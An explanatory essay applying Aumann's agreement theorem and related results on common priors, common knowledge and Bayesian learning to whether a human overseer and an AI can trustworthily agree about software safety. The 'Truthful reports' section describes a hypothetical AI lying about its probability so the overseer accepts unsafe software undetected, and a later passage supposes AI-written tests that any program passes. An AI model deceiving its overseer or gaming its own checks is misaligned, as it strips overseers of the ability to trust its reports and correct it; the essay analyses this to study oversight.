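# Can a human overseer and an AI reach trustworthy agreement without common priors?

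## What Aumann's agreement theorem says and what it assumes

Agreement theorems are mathematical results that give conditions under which reasoners who tell each other their opinions cannot keep disagreeing. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the best-known one in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people start from the same probabilities, and their current opinions about an event are common knowledge between them, those opinions must be the same, however different the information behind them. Economists and philosophers have argued ever since about what the theorem could mean for people, who do keep disagreeing. The question matters in practice when one party is an AI, because the human overseeing it may have little to go on except what the AI reports.

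An overseer is a person who must decide whether to accept an AI's judgement or action. Suppose an AI has finished a piece of software and the overseer has to decide whether to let it run. The AI puts the chance that the software is safe at 95%, and the overseer puts it at 60%. Each revises their estimate as the other reports, until both say 90%. The overseer may have gained only a shared number, since two parties can converge on an estimate that is inaccurate. If the AI picked its reports to get the software accepted, that could affect both whether they converge and whether the resulting estimate is accurate. Aumann's theorem concerns only convergence, and its premises need some explanation.

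### States, cells and common knowledge

The theory starts from a list of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is true. Each state specifies everything relevant, including whether the software is safe, the results of the AI's tests, and what the overseer noticed when reading the code. An event, such as "the software is safe", is the set of states in which it holds. Each party has a prior, which is the probabilities it assigns to the states before receiving the evidence. The parties have a common prior if each one's beliefs result from updating the same prior on what that party has learned.

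What a party learns takes the form of an information partition, a division of the possible states into cells such that the party cannot tell apart the states within one cell. If the true state is 1 and the AI's cell is {1, 2, 3}, the AI knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3 and nothing more. Its posterior, the probability it assigns to an event A after updating on this evidence, is the share of the cell's prior probability that lies inside A:

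posterior of A = p(A and cell) / p(cell)

With three equally likely states in the cell and one of them in A, the posterior is 1/3.

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann gave a small example to show that merely knowing each other's posteriors is not enough for his result. Suppose there are four equally likely states, w, x, y and z. The AI's cells are {w, x} and {y, z}, and the overseer's are {w, x, y} and {z}. The event is {w, z} and the true state is w, so the AI's posterior is 1/2 and the overseer's is 1/3. The AI knows the overseer's posterior, since the overseer would hold the cell {w, x, y} in both w and x. The overseer knows the AI's posterior, since it is 1/2 in both of the AI's cells. Each knows the other's posterior, yet they still differ. The posteriors are not common knowledge, because the overseer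 cannot rule out state y, where the AI would be unsure whether the overseer's posterior was 1/3 or 1. The overseer therefore does not know that the AI knows the overseer's posterior.

Suppose the overseer now says "1/3" aloud. The AI already knew this, but the announcement publicly rules out state z. If the true state were y, the AI could now work that out and would lower its probability to 0. When the AI instead repeats 1/2, the overseer can rule out y and also moves to 1/2.

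To find what is common knowledge in a given state, we start with the AI's cell containing the true state, add every overseer cell that overlaps it, then add every AI cell that overlaps the result, and repeat until nothing new is added. The resulting region contains every state that either party has to consider when reasoning about what the other thinks, what the other thinks they think, and so on to any depth. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains the whole region. In the four-state example, the region is all four states before anyone speaks, so the only common knowledge is that one of the four is the true state.

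### The theorem and its proof

Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, state the theorem in its usual modern form. If the members of a group start with a common prior, update it by Bayesian conditioning on their private information, and have common knowledge of their posteriors for an event, then those posteriors are identical.

The proof needs only the region just described, which is a union of the AI's whole cells and also a union of the overseer's, because the procedure that builds it never splits a cell. Suppose it is common knowledge that the AI's posterior for event A is q. Then the posterior must be q in every one of the AI's cells inside the region; otherwise, at some level of reasoning about each other's beliefs, one of them would have to allow for a different value. This means that the prior probability of A given each of these cells is q, so the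 prior probability of A given the whole region is also q. The same argument, applied to the overseer's cells, shows that the overseer's posterior, r, is also the prior probability of A given the region. Since both use the same region and the same prior, q = r.

Electoral boundaries illustrate this fairly well. If a party wins 40% of the vote in every district of a province, it wins 40% of the vote in the province. However the districts are redrawn, if the party's share is again the same in every district, that share must be 40%.

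Aumann wrote that he published the observation "with some diffidence" because it is mathematically trivial once one has the framework. This triviality shows how little the conclusion contains. The shared posterior is an average over a region that may be very large, and the argument holds whether the parties have learned nearly everything about the event or almost nothing.

### A conversation in nine states

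People's opinions are seldom common knowledge at the start, so they have to talk first. Aumann illustrated this with two people who share a uniform prior over the unknown bias of a coin. One sees a toss land heads and the other sees a different toss land tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If instead each has seen several tosses, and neither knows how many the other has seen, a probability of 2/3 could come from a single head or from three heads and a tail. One round of exchange may then not bring them to agreement, but Aumann claimed that further rounds would.

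The economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that if the set of states is finite, two parties who take turns announcing their posteriors will eventually stop revising them and agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) sets out the rule each listener follows. After hearing a posterior, the listener works out in which states the speaker would have announced it and rules out all the others.

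The following example applies the rule to nine equally likely states. The software is safe in states 3 and 4 and unsafe in the other seven. The AI's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. The overseer's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The true state is 1, so the software is unsafe, but neither party's evidence rules out that it is safe.

The AI goes first and reports 1/3, because one of the three states in its cell is safe. It would also have reported 1/3 from the cell {4, 5, 6}, but 0 from {7, 8, 9}, so the overseer rules out 7, 8 and 9. None of those states is in the overseer's own cell, {1, 2, 3, 4}, where two of the four states are safe, so the overseer reports 1/2.

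The AI then considers what the overseer would have said in other states. In state 5 or 6, the overseer would have been left with {5, 6} after ruling out 7 and 8, and would have said 0. The overseer did not say 0, so the state must be one of the first four. The AI's cell was already {1, 2, 3}, so it reports 1/3 again. In state 4, the AI would have narrowed {4, 5, 6} to {4} and reported 1. The overseer therefore rules out 4, is left with {1, 2, 3}, and says 1/3.

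| Speaker | Announced probability of "safe" | States the announcement rules out | States publicly left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Overseer | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| AI | 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Overseer | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

The AI gives the same number twice, but the overseer learns something different each time. The overseer changes their estimate because the AI did not give a different number, not because the AI was stubborn, as an onlooker might suppose. To make this inference, the overseer must know how the AI's cells are laid out and how the AI would have interpreted the overseer's own statement.

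In this process, the parties learn from each other's estimates rather than bargain over them. A forum review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever*, which shares the paper's title, illustrates this with a case in which the parties agree from the start. A coin is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, and someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. When Abigail reports her 90%, Benjamin learns that she saw heads, quite possibly on the other flip, and raises his estimate to about 94%. Abigail then does the same. Splitting the difference between their original estimates would have left both at 90% and ignored this evidence.

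The same review gives an example in which exchanging probabilities achieves nothing. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and consider whether the two numbers match. Whatever they roll, each assigns a probability of 1/6. Their agreement is common knowledge from the outset, and repeating "1/6" would reveal nothing about either roll. If Alice said "I rolled a six", Bob would know at once whether the numbers match. An overseer and an AI in this position would satisfy every premise of Aumann's theorem, but their shared opinion would be no better than the one they held before looking at any evidence.

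The announced probabilities alone also cannot show whether a conversation was rational. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show in their 2023 paper that, given suitable states and cells, any finite sequence of announced probabilities could open a perfectly rational dialogue, except that once one party announces 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately. Their proof works backwards from the last opinion, adding states at each step so that the earlier speaker would have announced the required number from every one of his cells and his announcement therefore reveals nothing. In one of their examples, the parties announce 1/4 four times in succession and then both switch to 3/4. In another, an expert always announces 3/4, while the listener announces 1/4 twice and then agrees. Someone who audits the transcript of an overseer's talk with an AI therefore cannot tell from it whether the parties were rational,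 and a few rounds of matching numbers do not prove that their opinions have stopped changing. How long the parties may take to reach their final opinions is a separate problem, about communication and computing power.

### The common prior

Without a common prior, the proof fails at its last step. The AI's and the overseer's posteriors are still averages over the region, but under different priors, so they need not match. In the simplest case, where neither has private information, an AI that starts at 95% and an overseer who starts at 60% can announce their numbers forever without giving each other a reason to change them.

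Aumann took the common-prior assumption from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people's probabilities should differ only where their information differs. Aumann granted that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly about probabilities. He did not think the evidence conclusive, since even people who respect each other's acumen may suspect each other of systematic bias. He also remarked that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an implicit exchange of information, but not if the differences are "innate". Whether reason requires people to share a prior is a separate dispute, which the theorem does not settle because it takes a shared prior as given.

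### Nearly common knowledge

Aumann thought two parties could easily get common knowledge of their posteriors by telling each other what they are and trusting each other. The philosopher Harvey Lederman is more doubtful. His dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, discusses an old puzzle in which two generals will win if both attack at dawn and lose if only one does, and can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy's camp. By the usual reasoning, each message needs a confirmation, which needs its own confirmation, so no number of messages gives the generals common knowledge and they never attack. Lederman finds it absurd that they would still not attack after seventeen messages had got through. He concludes that people act together well without common knowledge, and that they have it much less often than economists assume. If so, the theorem in its exact form applies to few real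 conversations.

The theorem still holds approximately if common knowledge is replaced by its standard weaker substitute, common p-belief, where p is a probability such as 0.9. A party p-believes an event if it gives the event probability p or more. An event is evident if, whenever it happens, everyone p-believes it. The posteriors are common p-belief if some evident event has happened and, in every state where that event happens, everyone p-believes that the posteriors have the values they have in the true state. When p = 1, this is nearly the same as common knowledge. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved that under a common prior such posteriors cannot differ by more than 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the bound to 1 − p.

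Neeman's argument is an approximate version of Aumann's. Each party has a region made up of its own cells and gives probability at least p to the overlap of the two regions. Let m be the prior probability of the event given the overlap. Each party's posterior is then at least pm and at most pm + (1 − p), where the upper bound allows for the event being certain outside the overlap. Both posteriors therefore lie in the same interval of width 1 − p.

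He also showed that no smaller bound holds in general. His example for p = 0.9 has three states, with prior probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. One party cannot tell the first state from the second, the other cannot tell the second from the third, and the event consists of the first two. In the middle state, the first party is certain of the event and the second gives it 90%. These opinions are common 0.9-belief, and neither party is making a mistake. Whether a ten-point gap matters to an overseer depends on the threshold for running the software. At p = 0.99 the gap shrinks to one point.

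Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, extend such bounds to arbitrary probability spaces, including those with a continuum of states. They bound the gap between the posteriors in terms of two tolerances, one for how nearly each party can tell whether it is in the relevant region and one for how much of that region lies outside the event in question. Their results also cover parties who exchange opinions over a noisy channel. So an overseer need not worry much that the exchange falls short of perfect common knowledge. But all these bounds still assume a common prior and Bayesian updating, and relax only the assumption about what the parties know of each other's opinions.

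### Updating, and knowing that the other updates

The theorem requires both parties to update by Bayes' rule on the cells of a partition. No human does this exactly, and Aumann himself pointed to the systematic biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described two years earlier. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argues that the proof also tacitly assumes common knowledge of which prior the parties share, and common knowledge that each updates correctly, knows what it knows, and has updated only on truths. The standard model introduces these assumptions by imposing its rules in every state, not just the actual one, because whatever holds in every state is automatically common knowledge. When Lederman imposes the rules only in the actual state, parties with a common prior can agree to disagree.

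His example about updating has six equally likely states and two characters, Arnheim and Diotima. Arnheim's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and Diotima's are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The event is {1, 6} and the true state is 1. Arnheim gives the event probability 1/3 in both of his cells. Diotima, who is in {1, 2}, correctly gives it 1/2. In her other cell the correct probability would be 1/4, but she would put too much weight on state 6 and get 1/2 again, so her posterior is 1/2 in every state. All of this is common knowledge, yet they disagree, even though they have the same prior and both updated on it correctly in the true state.

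The proof fails at the averaging step. If Diotima were reliable in every state, her posteriors would average over her cells to 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3, which is Arnheim's figure. Because she would make an error in state 3, that average no longer holds. She knows that the error has not occurred, but Arnheim cannot rule out state 3, so he learns nothing from her 1/2.

The example depends on a coincidence, because Diotima's faulty answer is exactly the number that correct reasoning gives in other states. If her faulty answer had been 0.4, her saying "1/2" would have told Arnheim that the state was 1 or 2, and he would have adopted 1/2 too. Lederman concedes that his finite examples feel artificial, and says that the more natural cases, with uncertainty over a whole range of probabilities, would need machinery irrelevant to the principle. He also grants that this example only exposes a hidden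 premise, common knowledge that both parties are rational, and does not show that people who have such knowledge can still disagree.

For that he has other examples. In one, two characters commonly know that they share a prior and that they update on it properly, but not which prior it is, and they settle at 2/3 and 1/2. In another, Clarisse looks from a distance at one of six rectangles and cannot make out differences of less than 0.6 centimetres in height or width. What she considers possible then varies from rectangle to rectangle in overlapping sets, which form no partition at all. Walter, who sees nothing, gives probability 2/3 to the event that the rectangle is one of the four extreme ones. Clarisse gives it 1/2 whichever one she is shown, because the two middling rectangles keep turning up among her possibilities. Adding up her posteriors counts those two several times over, so the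 averaging in Aumann's proof no longer works. This is a disturbing case for anybody who hopes to apply the theorem, since limited powers of discrimination are hardly exotic. (The parties may be ignorant of their own ignorance, though. Lederman notes that the theorem survives without the assumption that people know what they do not know.)

In the example closest to an overseer's situation, there are two possible states. One party is certain of the second state whichever is true, while the other regards both as possible. If the second state is true, they disagree even though neither has a false belief, both have updated correctly on their shared prior, and each has a correct belief about the other's opinion, believes that the other does too, and so on. For an overseer, the second state could be "the software is safe", and the party that is always certain of it could be the AI. When the software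 is safe, the AI is right, but the overseer thinks it might have been just as sure if the software had been unsafe, and so has no reason to change their opinion. The disagreement requires only that the overseer allows that the AI may be confidently wrong, and doesn't depend on a numerical coincidence.

### Truthful reports

Aumann's argument that conversation leads to common knowledge assumes that the two parties trust each other. The nine-state conversation shows what can happen when that trust is misplaced. The true state is 1, and the software is unsafe. Suppose the AI reports 1/3 as before, the overseer answers 1/2, and the AI then falsely reports 1. The overseer follows the rule, infers that the state must be 4, and announces 1. Their reports now agree that the unsafe software is certainly safe, and nothing in the sequence of numbers reveals the lie. An AI with an interest in the overseer's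 decision might well send such a report.

### Where a human and an AI are likeliest to fall short

Common knowledge of what each party has announced is probably the easiest of the theorem's premises to approximate, since both can read the same transcript, and the bounds of Monderer and Samet and of Neeman still apply when common knowledge falls slightly short. The common prior is much less likely to hold, because an AI's starting probabilities come from its training and an overseer's come from schooling and experience. Even if the two had the same prior on some question, Lederman's examples show that both would also need to know that they share it and which prior it is.

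Common knowledge of sound updating is hardly more plausible. The human overseer does not apply Bayes' rule to an explicit list of states, and the AI presumably knows this. The overseer, in turn, has reason to suspect that the AI is sometimes sure of falsehoods. The overseer would also need to know what the AI would have reported in every other state. Human listeners tend to get stuck at this step, as in the forum review's example: "So your credence is now 70%, which implies … umm … I got nothing."

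Unlike its other premises, the premise of truthful reports is one the theorem doesn't help with at all. A shortfall in common knowledge reduces agreement by a few points, whereas a false report can leave the overseer badly wrong even when the overseer and the AI agree perfectly.

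## Different priors: when disagreement is rational and how much agreement survives

Two states, "safe" and "unsafe", are enough to produce a disagreement that talking cannot settle. Suppose neither party has private evidence about which state holds, and the AI's prior for "safe" is 0.9 while the overseer's is 0.1. The AI would report 90% in either state and the overseer 10%, so neither learns anything about the state from the other's report. Both update correctly and each knows the other's opinion and prior, yet the gap stays at 80 percentage points however long they talk.

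They would also be eager to bet against each other. If each staked a dollar, the AI on "safe" and the overseer on "unsafe", each would expect to gain 80 cents, although one can win only what the other loses. A common prior would prevent such a bet.

### Does reason require a common prior?

Harsanyi, from whom Aumann took the common-prior assumption, would have said that somebody in this example has made a mistake, since both parties have the same information. According to Hédoin's *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (2016), Harsanyi believed that rationality fixes a unique set of probabilities in a given situation. One of his criteria for finding them was the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. By that principle, the AI and the overseer should both have started at 50%.

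Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defended the common prior assumption by comparing probabilities with tastes. The statistician Leonard Savage had shown how to derive from a person's choices both their probabilities and their utilities, which measure how much they want each outcome. Economists let utilities vary from person to person but usually give everyone the same prior, and Aumann thought they had good reason to. He argued that it makes no sense to ask for unbiased tastes, but people do try to make unbiased estimates, criticise each other for wishful thinking and ask experts for probabilities. He saw "no rational basis" for disagreement between people who have always received exactly the same information.

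He also showed what economists would have to accept if they dropped the assumption. In one of his games, sound play gives one player a gain of 1 at the other's expense. If the players may have different priors, both can instead gamble for stakes of 9, each believing that their own chance of winning is 2/3. Each then expects to gain 3, even though one player's gain is always the other's loss. This is awkward for a theory of conflict, but it doesn't prove that either player is irrational. The point about experts is also weaker than it looks. We consult experts because they know more than we do, and that leaves open whether two experts who know the same things must agree.

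Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, pressed Aumann's question of why only utilities should be personal when Savage's theory derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each person. Hédoin reports that Morris found most justifications for the common prior to be pragmatic. For instance, economists fear that they could explain anything if they could choose a different prior for each person. Hédoin replies that they already choose different utilities for each person, which is no less ad hoc.

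The economist Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that the meaning of the prior is unclear. His note, *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (reprinted 2023), considers two readings. The prior may be what people actually believed before their evidence arrived, but Bayesian theory doesn't require them to have believed the same thing. Alternatively, the model may describe only what people believe now, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. The earlier stage is then just a device for representing current beliefs, and Gul argues that an assumption about it has no meaning.

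A theorem that Morris himself proved for finite models partly answers the second objection. Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, explains that it links priors to present behaviour. The parties' current beliefs could have come from a common prior if and only if there is no bet between them that every party expects to profit from in every state. The assumption therefore has content even if no earlier stage ever existed, though the theorem doesn't settle whether rational people must satisfy it.

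Aumann replied to Gul that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, like many of the situations that axioms describe. He proved that if people with the same information always have the same probabilities, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. Hédoin finds this circular because the first condition restates the common-prior assumption, and he seems to be right. Aumann also wrote that there was "no evidence or even argument" that people could knowingly hold different priors. Hédoin offers sports betting as a counterexample.

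The dispute changes slightly when one party is an AI, because its developer can document how its opinions formed. The AI's 90% depends on the code and text in its training data. A defender of common priors could count all of that as information and look for the shared prior at a stage before training. But an untrained network has no opinions about software, so this stage would again be hypothetical, and nobody knows how to calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data. Even if the defender is right in principle, the overseer can't tell how much of the 80-point gap reflects information that only the AI has.

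Hédoin considers the more modest idea that people may share priors because they belong to the same community and this membership is common knowledge. An AI trained on human writing has presumably picked up many of a community's expectations, but it would be rash to treat this as common knowledge. Hédoin also admits that it is unclear how membership alone could give people exactly the same priors.

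### Disputes about where priors came from

The economist Robin Hanson has a different argument for common priors, based on the consistency of a single person's beliefs. People can be uncertain about how they came to have their priors, but the usual models rule this out by making every prior automatically common knowledge. You might think, for example, that you had an equal chance of inheriting your mother's gene for optimism or your father's gene for pessimism. And if you learned that your firm belief that fleas sing came from an experiment on your brain, you would have reason to drop that belief.

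To represent these beliefs, Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, adds an imaginary earlier stage at which a person does not yet know which prior anyone will receive. The person's beliefs at this stage are a pre-prior, q, which covers both the ordinary states and the possible assignments of priors. Different people may have different pre-priors. Hanson's one requirement, which he calls pre-rationality, is that a person's actual prior must be what they would get by updating their pre-prior on the news of who received which prior. For the AI and an event E, this means:

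q(E, given that the AI has prior P and the overseer has prior P′) = P(E)

Now suppose the AI thinks E would be just as likely if the two priors had been swapped. The condition also applies to the swapped case, where the AI has P′ and the probability of E is P′(E). So P(E) = P′(E), which in the two-state example would make 0.9 equal to 0.1. A pre-rational AI that keeps its 90% must therefore believe that the software would have been much less likely to be safe if the AI had received the 0.1 prior and the overseer the 0.9.

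The requirement is lopsided, because each party must believe that its own prior tracks the truth and that, given its own prior, the other party's prior carries no further information about E. Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Each must think that he would have favoured a finite universe only if one were more likely, and that his colleague's opinion is connected to the truth only through his own. If they differ because of their genes, neither can believe this, because the rules of inheritance are the same for both and the size of the universe doesn't affect which genes a person inherits. Hanson makes a similar point about culture, since ordinary accounts of how children copy adults give no reason to think that some children end up with more accurate starting assumptions.

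Critics can reject the requirement itself, because the earlier stage never existed and every chain of justification has to start from something. They might keep a prior while admitting that an arbitrary process produced it. Hanson addresses a narrower worry, that people learn about their genes and upbringing only after they already have priors. His results still hold if one adds this background knowledge to both sides of the condition. So an AI cannot dismiss the argument just because it already had a prior when it learned how its developer trained it.

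Hanson doesn't discuss AI, but training is an unusually clear case of a process that produces priors. Parts of it, such as the random numbers developers start from, have nothing to do with whether a particular piece of software is safe. Suppose the AI would start at 90% with one set of random numbers and at 70% with another. The random numbers are no more connected with the software than the astronomers' genes are with the size of the universe, so a pre-rational AI could not let its estimate depend on which set its developer happened to use. If two copies trained from different random numbers disagree for no other reason, at least one of them violates the condition. The same goes for a general tendency to sound confident, if the AI acquired it because its trainers rewarded it.

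The AI's training data include millions of examples of working and broken programs, which are evidence about whether a new program works. Hanson would count what the AI learns from them as information, not as part of its prior. If that information explains the disagreement, the AI can in principle share the evidence, and the overseer has a reason to revise their view.

Hanson's symmetry argument has less force between a human and an AI than between siblings, because training and schooling are different processes. The AI may claim that its training rewarded correct predictions about code, while the overseer suspects that it rewarded answers people liked. They can then keep different priors without violating pre-rationality, provided that they disagree about which process produces more accurate priors. Their dispute about the software becomes a dispute about training, which is an improvement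 because the developer's records and the AI's accuracy on past cases provide evidence about it. The overseer has to accept the same scrutiny. If the 10% comes from a cautious temperament, pre-rationality doesn't justify keeping it any more than it justifies the AI in keeping a prior that came from random numbers.

### Almost common priors

If the parties can't establish that they share a prior, they may still be close to sharing one. Hellman shows that Aumann's theorem degrades gradually in that case, much as it does when common knowledge is slightly imperfect. He measures closeness by the prior distance, δ, which depends on the posteriors each party would hold in each of its cells. Many priors can lead to the same posteriors, because once a party knows which cell it is in, only the way its prior divides probability within that cell matters. Hellman therefore takes the set of priors that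 would explain each party's posteriors and finds the two closest priors, one from each set. The prior distance is half the sum of the differences between them across all states.

If the parties' posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they can differ by at most δ. When δ is 0, there is a common prior and the result is Aumann's theorem. When δ is 0.05 and the AI's posterior is 95%, the overseer's must be at least 90%. In the two-state example, neither party has private evidence, so each set contains a single prior. The priors differ by 0.8 in each state, which gives δ = 1.6 / 2 = 0.8. The parties' posteriors also differ by 0.8, so no smaller bound could hold in general.

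Hellman has a matching result about bets. If δ is below one in a billion, a bet must put billions of dollars at stake in some states before it can be common knowledge that both parties expect to gain more than a few pennies from it.

Parties who started with quite different priors can still have a prior distance of zero. Hellman gives an example with eight states. Player 1, here the AI, assigns 1/9 to each of the first six states and 1/6 to each of the last two, while the overseer assigns 1/16 to each of the first four and 3/16 to each of the others. The AI therefore thinks it 56% likely that the state is one of the last four, and the overseer thinks it 75% likely. The AI then learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8}, and the overseer learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Each regards the states within the set they learn as equally likely. A uniform prior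 of 1/8 per state would have led both to the same posteriors they now hold, so Aumann's theorem applies in full and their original disagreement no longer matters. Hellman advises ignoring the priors people once had and looking only at those that could explain what they believe now.

He also proves that further evidence, in the sense of splitting the parties' cells, never increases the prior distance and eventually brings it to zero. For two parties, the number of splits needed is at most the number of states, minus the number of cells they start with, plus one. The proof uses a condition on partitions that Hellman found with Dov Samet. In the two-state example, the maximum is one split. Suppose the AI runs a conclusive test. It will then be certain which state holds, as it would have been if it had started with the overseer's prior, so that prior can serve as a common one. When the AI truthfully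 reports the result, the overseer accepts it. But the overseer must know that the test is conclusive, and a realistic question has an enormous number of states, so it may require an enormous number of splits.

The distance measured over all the states at once can be small even when the parties disagree sharply. Suppose both think it 99% likely that the AI will face only ordinary inputs. Of the remaining 1%, the AI gives 0.9 percentage points to "unusual inputs, safe" and 0.1 to "unusual inputs, unsafe", while the overseer does the reverse. Their priors differ by less than one percentage point on every event. Then both learn that the inputs are unusual. The AI now gives "safe" a probability of 90% and the overseer gives it 10%, and both probabilities are common knowledge. Yet the prior distance across all three states has fallen to zero, because a prior that puts all its probability on ordinary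 inputs is technically compatible with what both parties believe in every cell.

Hellman's bound on disagreement avoids this problem by assuming that the states form a single region of the kind used in Aumann's proof, with no part cut off from the rest by common knowledge. After the news about the inputs, we have to measure the distance over the two unusual states alone, where it is 0.8. Years of agreement on routine cases may therefore be no evidence that the overseer and the AI will be close in a rare case, and the overseer's decision often matters most in rare cases.

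### When shared evidence outweighs the priors

Savage, as Aumann recalls, liked to point out that after enough observations all "reasonable" priors lead to similar conclusions. The mechanism is easiest to see with odds, which compare the probability that a statement is true with the probability that it is false. A prior of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9:1, and a prior of 0.1 to odds of 1:9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the software is safe than if it is unsafe. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

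posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Moving the overseer from odds of 1:9 to 19:1 (95%) requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 × 9 = 171. The same evidence moves the AI from 9:1 to 1,539:1.

| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | AI | Overseer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| 9 | 98.8% | 50% | 48.8 |
| 81 | 99.86% | 90% | 9.9 |
| 171 | 99.94% | 95% | 4.9 |
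| 8,991 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Several weak tests together can produce a ratio above 171. If safe software is twice as likely as unsafe software to pass each of a series of independent tests, eight passes in a row give a ratio of 256 and raise the overseer's probability that the software is safe to 96.6%. Seven passes give a ratio of only 128 and a probability of 93.4%.

The AI's odds remain 81 times the overseer's in every row, and their probabilities converge only because both are approaching 100%. The remaining gap can still matter when the stakes are high. If the rule is to run the software only at 99.9%, a ratio of 171 is enough for the AI, but the overseer would need evidence more than fifty times as strong.

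The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Suppose two people observe the same endless stream of evidence, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Then each can be certain that their forecasts of all future evidence will eventually become nearly identical. The priors need not be close, but the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and its condition is stricter than it looks. If the AI is sure that exactly 90% of tests will pass in the long run, and the overseer is sure of 60%, each gives zero probability to what the other expects. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, a paper on learning and the merging of beliefs, argues that theorists need "genuine, substantive restrictions on beliefs".

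The theorem also concerns forecasts of future evidence, but the overseer wants to know whether the software is safe. No number of test results will settle that question unless the parties agree on how test results relate to safety.

### When the parties read the evidence differently

The table assumes that both parties assign the same likelihood ratio to the evidence. Suppose instead that the AI wrote the tests, and the overseer suspects that any program would pass them. For the overseer, each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a million passes leave the overseer's estimate at 10%. These two parties openly disagree about the tests from the start, but much smaller differences can have the same effect.

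This time, both parties start at 50% that the software is safe, so their priors about safety can't cause any disagreement. If the tests work as designed, safe software passes 90% of them and unsafe software passes 60%. Both parties are 99% confident that the tests do work as designed, and they differ only over the remaining 1%. The AI thinks faulty tests would be too strict, with safe software passing 75% and unsafe software 45%. The overseer thinks faulty tests would be too lenient, with safe software passing 95% and unsafe software 75%. Before the first test, the AI puts the chance of a pass at 74.9% and the overseer puts it at 75.1%.

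They run 200 tests and the software passes 150. If the tests worked, safe software would pass more and unsafe software would pass fewer, so both conclude that the tests are faulty. The AI is now 99.5% sure that the software is safe, while the overseer puts the chance of that at about one in a million. They began with the same opinion about the software and almost the same expectations about the tests, saw the same results, and updated correctly. More tests from the same set would only make each more certain. Their forecasts of the evidence have converged, with both giving the next test about a 75% chance of passing, even though they now disagree almost completely about safety.

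*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this weakness is general. The earlier results on merging assume that people know how likely each signal is under each hypothesis. In any such model, adding even vanishingly small uncertainty about those likelihoods can leave a substantial gap between people's beliefs after infinitely many signals. Acemoglu and colleagues also characterise the conditions under which the effect stays small. In the example above, each party initially thought a pass rate of about 75% had only a 0.5% chance, and a rate near 60% or 90% would have brought their beliefs together.

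An overseer who finds such a gap should therefore ask for a different kind of evidence. Running the same tests on programs that both parties already know to be safe would show whether the tests are too strict or too lenient, and the AI and the overseer would agree on how to interpret the results. This only works if there are cases whose answers both already know. If the AI is far more capable than the overseer, it may be hard to find cases whose answers the overseer knows independently.

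### What a transcript can reveal about priors

Most ways of checking for a common prior require knowing everything the parties know and believe, including what they would have believed in other states of the world. *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet, 2022) gives a test that needs only the two sequences of probabilities the parties report in a conversation. In each round, both parties simultaneously and truthfully report their probabilities for a fixed event, then update on what they have heard.

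Two people with a common prior are in a sense one person with different information. If we splice their reports together, taking the AI's number from one round and the overseer's from the next, the result should look like the record of a single learner. A single learner can change their mind only so much in total, because each change requires ruling out states that held some of the remaining probability. Suppose the safe states' share of that probability rises from 50% to 75%. Evidence cannot add probability to them, so the learner must have ruled out states holding at least a third of what remained before the change. A learner who kept swinging between 50% and 75% would soon have ruled out almost all the probability they started with.

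For reports that stay away from 0 and 1, the test is whether three sums are all finite: the total movement of the AI's reports over the whole conversation, the total movement of the overseer's reports, and the sum of the gaps between them in each round. The gap must therefore shrink to zero quickly enough for its sum to be finite. Gaps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet this requirement because they add up to 1, but gaps of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on don't, because their sum is infinite.

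Di Tillio and colleagues construct a conversation that fails in this way. The first party reports 50%, 50%, 42%, 42%, 38% and so on downwards. The second party's first report can be any lower number, and its later reports are 17%, 17%, 22%, 22% and so on upwards. Both move steadily towards about 31%. The two cannot have a common prior, because the gaps between their reports are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, but an onlooker would take this for a model conversation. Convergence alone is therefore not a sign of a common prior.

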